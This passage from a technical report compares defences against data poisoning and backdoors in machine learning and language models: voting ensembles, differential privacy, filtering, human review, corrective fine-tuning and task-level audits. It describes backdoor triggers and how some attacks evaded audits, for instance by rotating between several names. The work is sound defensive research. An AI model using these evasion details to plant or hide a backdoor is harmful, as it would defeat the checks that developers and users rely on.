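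With augmentation, models were about as accurate as before when trained on half as much CIFAR-10 data, or on a quarter to a third as much traffic sign data. This allowed more voters of the same quality, and the number of poisoned examples tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. The augmented models were also trained for three to five times as many passes and with different settings, so augmentation may not explain the whole improvement. For the dataset of 1,000 examples, reducing n₀ from 100 to 50 would allow 20 voters and raise the limit from 4 poisoned examples to 9.

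Features learned elsewhere can lower n₀ much further. Levine and Feizi considered an attacker who can change labels but not images, so all the voters could safely share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. A pretrained model might help a developer with little data in the same way, but if that model already contains a backdoor, the vote offers no protection because every voter inherits it.

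*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), gets a slightly better guarantee from the same data. It divides the dataset into kd small parts and gives each part to d different voters. Each of the kd voters is still trained on about 1/k of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the voters. But the developer can check how those particular d voters voted. If some already predicted the wrong label, poisoning them can't take votes away from the right label. The share of test images with a guaranteed correct label rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs. The method requires training d times as many models, and each still needs n₀ examples.

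### When the guarantee is too pessimistic

The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote, but many models can withstand more. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. If ten models vote unanimously and each needs 30 changed labels to switch its vote, overturning the result takes about 150 changes instead of five.

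On CIFAR-10, ten voters assessed this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 voters did. This helps with small datasets, which can't support many voters. But the method covers only changed labels, and its exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. An earlier exact method was so slow that it worked only for datasets of a few hundred examples, a rare case in which having little data makes a guarantee easier to obtain.

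Experiments with backdoors also suggest that voting can protect against more changes to the training data than it guarantees. Wang and Feizi added a black square to some ImageNet training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. Sixteen voters can guarantee a result against at most seven or eight changes, depending on how ties are broken, but in the experiments they offered some protection against far more.

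| Poisoned pictures | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |

Splitting the training data among several models that vote also divides the poisoned examples among them. With 32 poisoned pictures and 16 parts, each model gets about two, which is often too few to learn the backdoor. If every model needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples, an attacker needs enough for at least half of the voters. Fifty poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor one language model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but with ten voters each model would get only about five. Whether five would be enough in a part of 100 examples is untested. The sixteen ImageNet voters were also too inaccurate on ordinary pictures to be useful.

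### Voting on text

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a change to one token can affect all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Ghitu and Wicker (2026), extends voting to text generation. It distinguishes between preventing any change to the text and preventing a particular harmful output.

Suppose ten models vote on the next word, and three words get four, three and three votes. Moving one vote from the first word to the second changes the result. But an attacker who wants a harmful word with no votes to win outright has to move four votes, because moving three would at best produce a tie. A small set of models may therefore be able to rule out a specific dangerous command even if it can't guarantee the exact wording of the output.

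In tests of agents that call software tools, the method could rule out chosen harmful calls even when an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. Voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But running many language models for every answer takes a lot of computation, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the delay as an open problem.

### Filtering and differential privacy

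A developer can also try to remove the poison by filtering out unusual examples instead of dividing the data. But genuine data contains many unusual examples too, as Souly and colleagues point out about the related practice of screening a model's inputs for anomalies. Suppose one type of genuine example makes up 1% of the data and a filter discards 80% of those examples. A dataset of 100,000 examples would keep 200 of them, but a dataset of 1,000 would keep two, probably too few to learn from.

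Discarding ordinary examples also reduces accuracy more when the dataset is small. If the error rate on clean data is 100/N, where N is the number of examples, losing a fifth of them raises it from 10% to 12.5% at N = 1,000, but only from 0.1% to 0.125% at N = 100,000. The protection is also uncertain, because attackers can design poison to look normal. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that defences of this kind often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

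Differential privacy keeps all the examples but limits the influence of each one. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a model learns from. Wang and colleagues point out that the same property helps against poisoning, because a model that depends little on any single example is harder to manipulate. Formally, changing one training example may alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^λ, where a smaller λ means stronger protection. (The usual symbol is ε, but this report uses ε for the poison share.) Changing m examples can alter the probability by at most a factor of e^(λm).

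If λ = 0.1 and an unwanted behaviour would arise by chance in 0.1% of training runs, 20 poisoned examples can raise that probability to at most 0.74%. With 70, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. These limits don't depend on N.

The loss of accuracy depends on the size of the dataset. Replacing one of N numbers between 0 and 1 can shift their average by at most 1/N, and the standard method hides that shift by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/(λN). The next table compares this noise with ordinary sampling error for λ = 0.1 and numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3.

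| N | Sampling error | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.00095 | 0.00014 |

In the small dataset, the protection adds more error than sampling does. In the large one, it adds very little, and the developer could reduce λ to 0.001, accept noise of 0.014, and protect against a hundred times as many poisoned examples. Private training of neural networks similarly caps each example's influence on an update and adds noise, which matters less when there are more examples to average over.

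### Reading, tracing and retraining

People can read all of a small dataset, which is a clear advantage in defending it. At two minutes per example, reading 1,000 examples takes about 33 hours, while reading 100,000 takes over 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

Spot checks also work better on small datasets when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. Suppose 50 examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads 100 chosen at random. The chance that the reviewer reads at least one poisoned example is 99.5% if the dataset has 1,000 examples but only 5% if it has 100,000. Even if the reviewer recognises just one poisoned example in five, the chance of catching at least one in the small dataset is about 64%.

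A reviewer may catch one poisoned example and miss others. Someone who reads all 1,000 examples and recognises a fifth of the poisoned ones leaves about 40 behind, which may be nearly enough for a backdoor. If the developer has recorded who supplied each example, they can remove everything that came from the same source as a poisoned one.

Such records could also improve the vote. If each supplier's examples all go into one part, a supplier can change only one vote, however many poisoned examples it sends. Ten clinics with 100 records each would provide ten voters, and a unanimous result would withstand four dishonest clinics instead of four poisoned records. This protection fails if an attacker can pose as several suppliers, and the models may be less accurate if the clinics treat very different patients. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that groups data by when it was collected,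 which protects against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough.

Some poison can't be detected by reading the data. For example, nobody could tell from the number lists used by Clarke and colleagues that they would teach a model to answer in German. Spotting wrong medical advice may require a specialist, who costs much more per hour than a general reviewer.

Retraining can help find poisoned data that people miss when they read the examples. A developer with ten suppliers and 1,000 examples can leave out each supplier in turn and see whether a suspicious behaviour disappears. That takes ten short training runs, while doing the same with 100,000 examples takes a hundred times as much computation. One run per supplier may not be enough, though, because a backdoor might seem to vanish by chance. Pallakonda and colleagues' results varied widely between runs on the same mix of data.

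The method can also identify the wrong supplier as the source of the poison. If the poison needs contrast examples to work and most of these come from one honest supplier, removing that supplier's data disables the backdoor, just as removing the poison would. And the developer needs a test that reveals the behaviour, which for a backdoor usually means knowing the trigger.

### Training against a known behaviour

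A developer who knows what a poisoned model does wrong can greatly reduce that behavior with a small amount of further training. Souly and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5-turbo models to switch to German after a trigger, one with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. They then fine-tuned both models on German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, and 100 or more brought it below 30%, though not to zero.

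They also tried this on Pythia, the open model they had poisoned during pretraining. Training on 2,000 corrective examples lowered the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 ordinary examples. Removing a backdoor from Llama with harmless instructions had taken about 100,000 examples. The models and backdoors differ, so the comparison is rough, but examples aimed at the behaviour seem far more effective than general clean data. Even a developer with a very small dataset could write a hundred of them.

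To write corrective examples, the defender has to know which behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues could choose theirs because they had planted the backdoor themselves. They didn't need to know the trigger to write the examples, which makes the defence somewhat easier, but someone who had never suspected that the model might switch languages would have had no reason to write them. Developers can train against familiar dangers in advance, for example by pairing harmful requests with refusals, but this wouldn't obviously help against a backdoor that makes an agent secretly send out a user's credentials.

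The result may also depend on how the backdoors were created. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's service probably stored the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor in a relatively small number of added weights, which could make it easier to erase. They cite experiments in which backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived later safety training, particularly in larger models.

### Auditing a finished model task by task

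*Localize-and-Detect* audits language models for attacks like those in *PoisonForge*, which plant chosen content in a model's answers on a single task. The auditor doesn't know what behaviour to look for and can't see the training data, but can query both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

The audit begins with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. It compares the base and fine-tuned models' probabilities for each next token and selects the three tasks where fine-tuning changed them most. It then samples 90 answers per task from each model and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

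The researchers fine-tuned 108 Llama and 108 Qwen models, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the correct task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of its misses were on weak attacks. It identified the correct task for 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

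Comparing probabilities first was essential. When the researchers skipped that step and searched the answers for all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also makes a model use certain phrases more often.

Attacks that used fewer poisoned examples were harder to trace. For Llama, the audit's three selected tasks included the attacked one for 30 of 36 models with 50 poisoned examples, but for only 18 of 36 with ten. The audit worked better when the fine-tuning dataset was narrow. In a test on 12 models, it named the correct task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when the data covered 40 or 100, because harmless changes on other tasks filled the three selections. Selecting ten tasks instead of three brought the result back to eight, but required 3.3 times as much sampling of answers.

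This method requires less knowledge of the attack than corrective fine-tuning does, but it still requires some. Without the attacked task on its list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. It can also miss content that the base model already uses, which is why two of the three successful attacks that inserted the word "Birds" into verse went undetected. An attacker who rotated between five names for the same thing also avoided detection, because no single name appeared often enough. The audit's prompts would rarely contain an artificial trigger, so they would probably not activate a conventional backdoor.

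### What each defence needs

| Defence | Data | Labour | Computation | Knowledge of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | n₀ examples per voter | Little | k models for every answer | None |
| Filtering | Enough to show what is normal | Little | Little | Some idea of how poison looks |
| Differential privacy | Enough to outweigh the noise | Little | One modified training run | None |
| Complete review | No extra data | About 33 hours per 1,000 examples | None | Ability to recognise poison |
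| Retraining without each supplier | No extra data | Record-keeping | At least one run per supplier | A test that reveals the behaviour |
| Corrective fine-tuning | About 100 examples or more | Writing the examples | One short run | The behaviour |
| Task-level audit | Prompts and the base model | Listing the tasks | Thousands of queries | A list that includes the task |

Voting and differential privacy require no knowledge of the attack, but they are weakest when data is scarce. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, spending 33 hours reading them all is probably more useful than a guarantee against four poisoned examples, unless the poison is invisible to people. At 100,000 examples, the case for voting is stronger, because reading everything takes years and voting can withstand up to 499 poisoned examples.

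Corrective fine-tuning and the task-level audit depend less on the size of the original dataset, and they can complement each other. For example, if an audit finds a country's name in most of a model's poems, the developer knows which corrective examples to write. Both should come after the developer has merged all the data.
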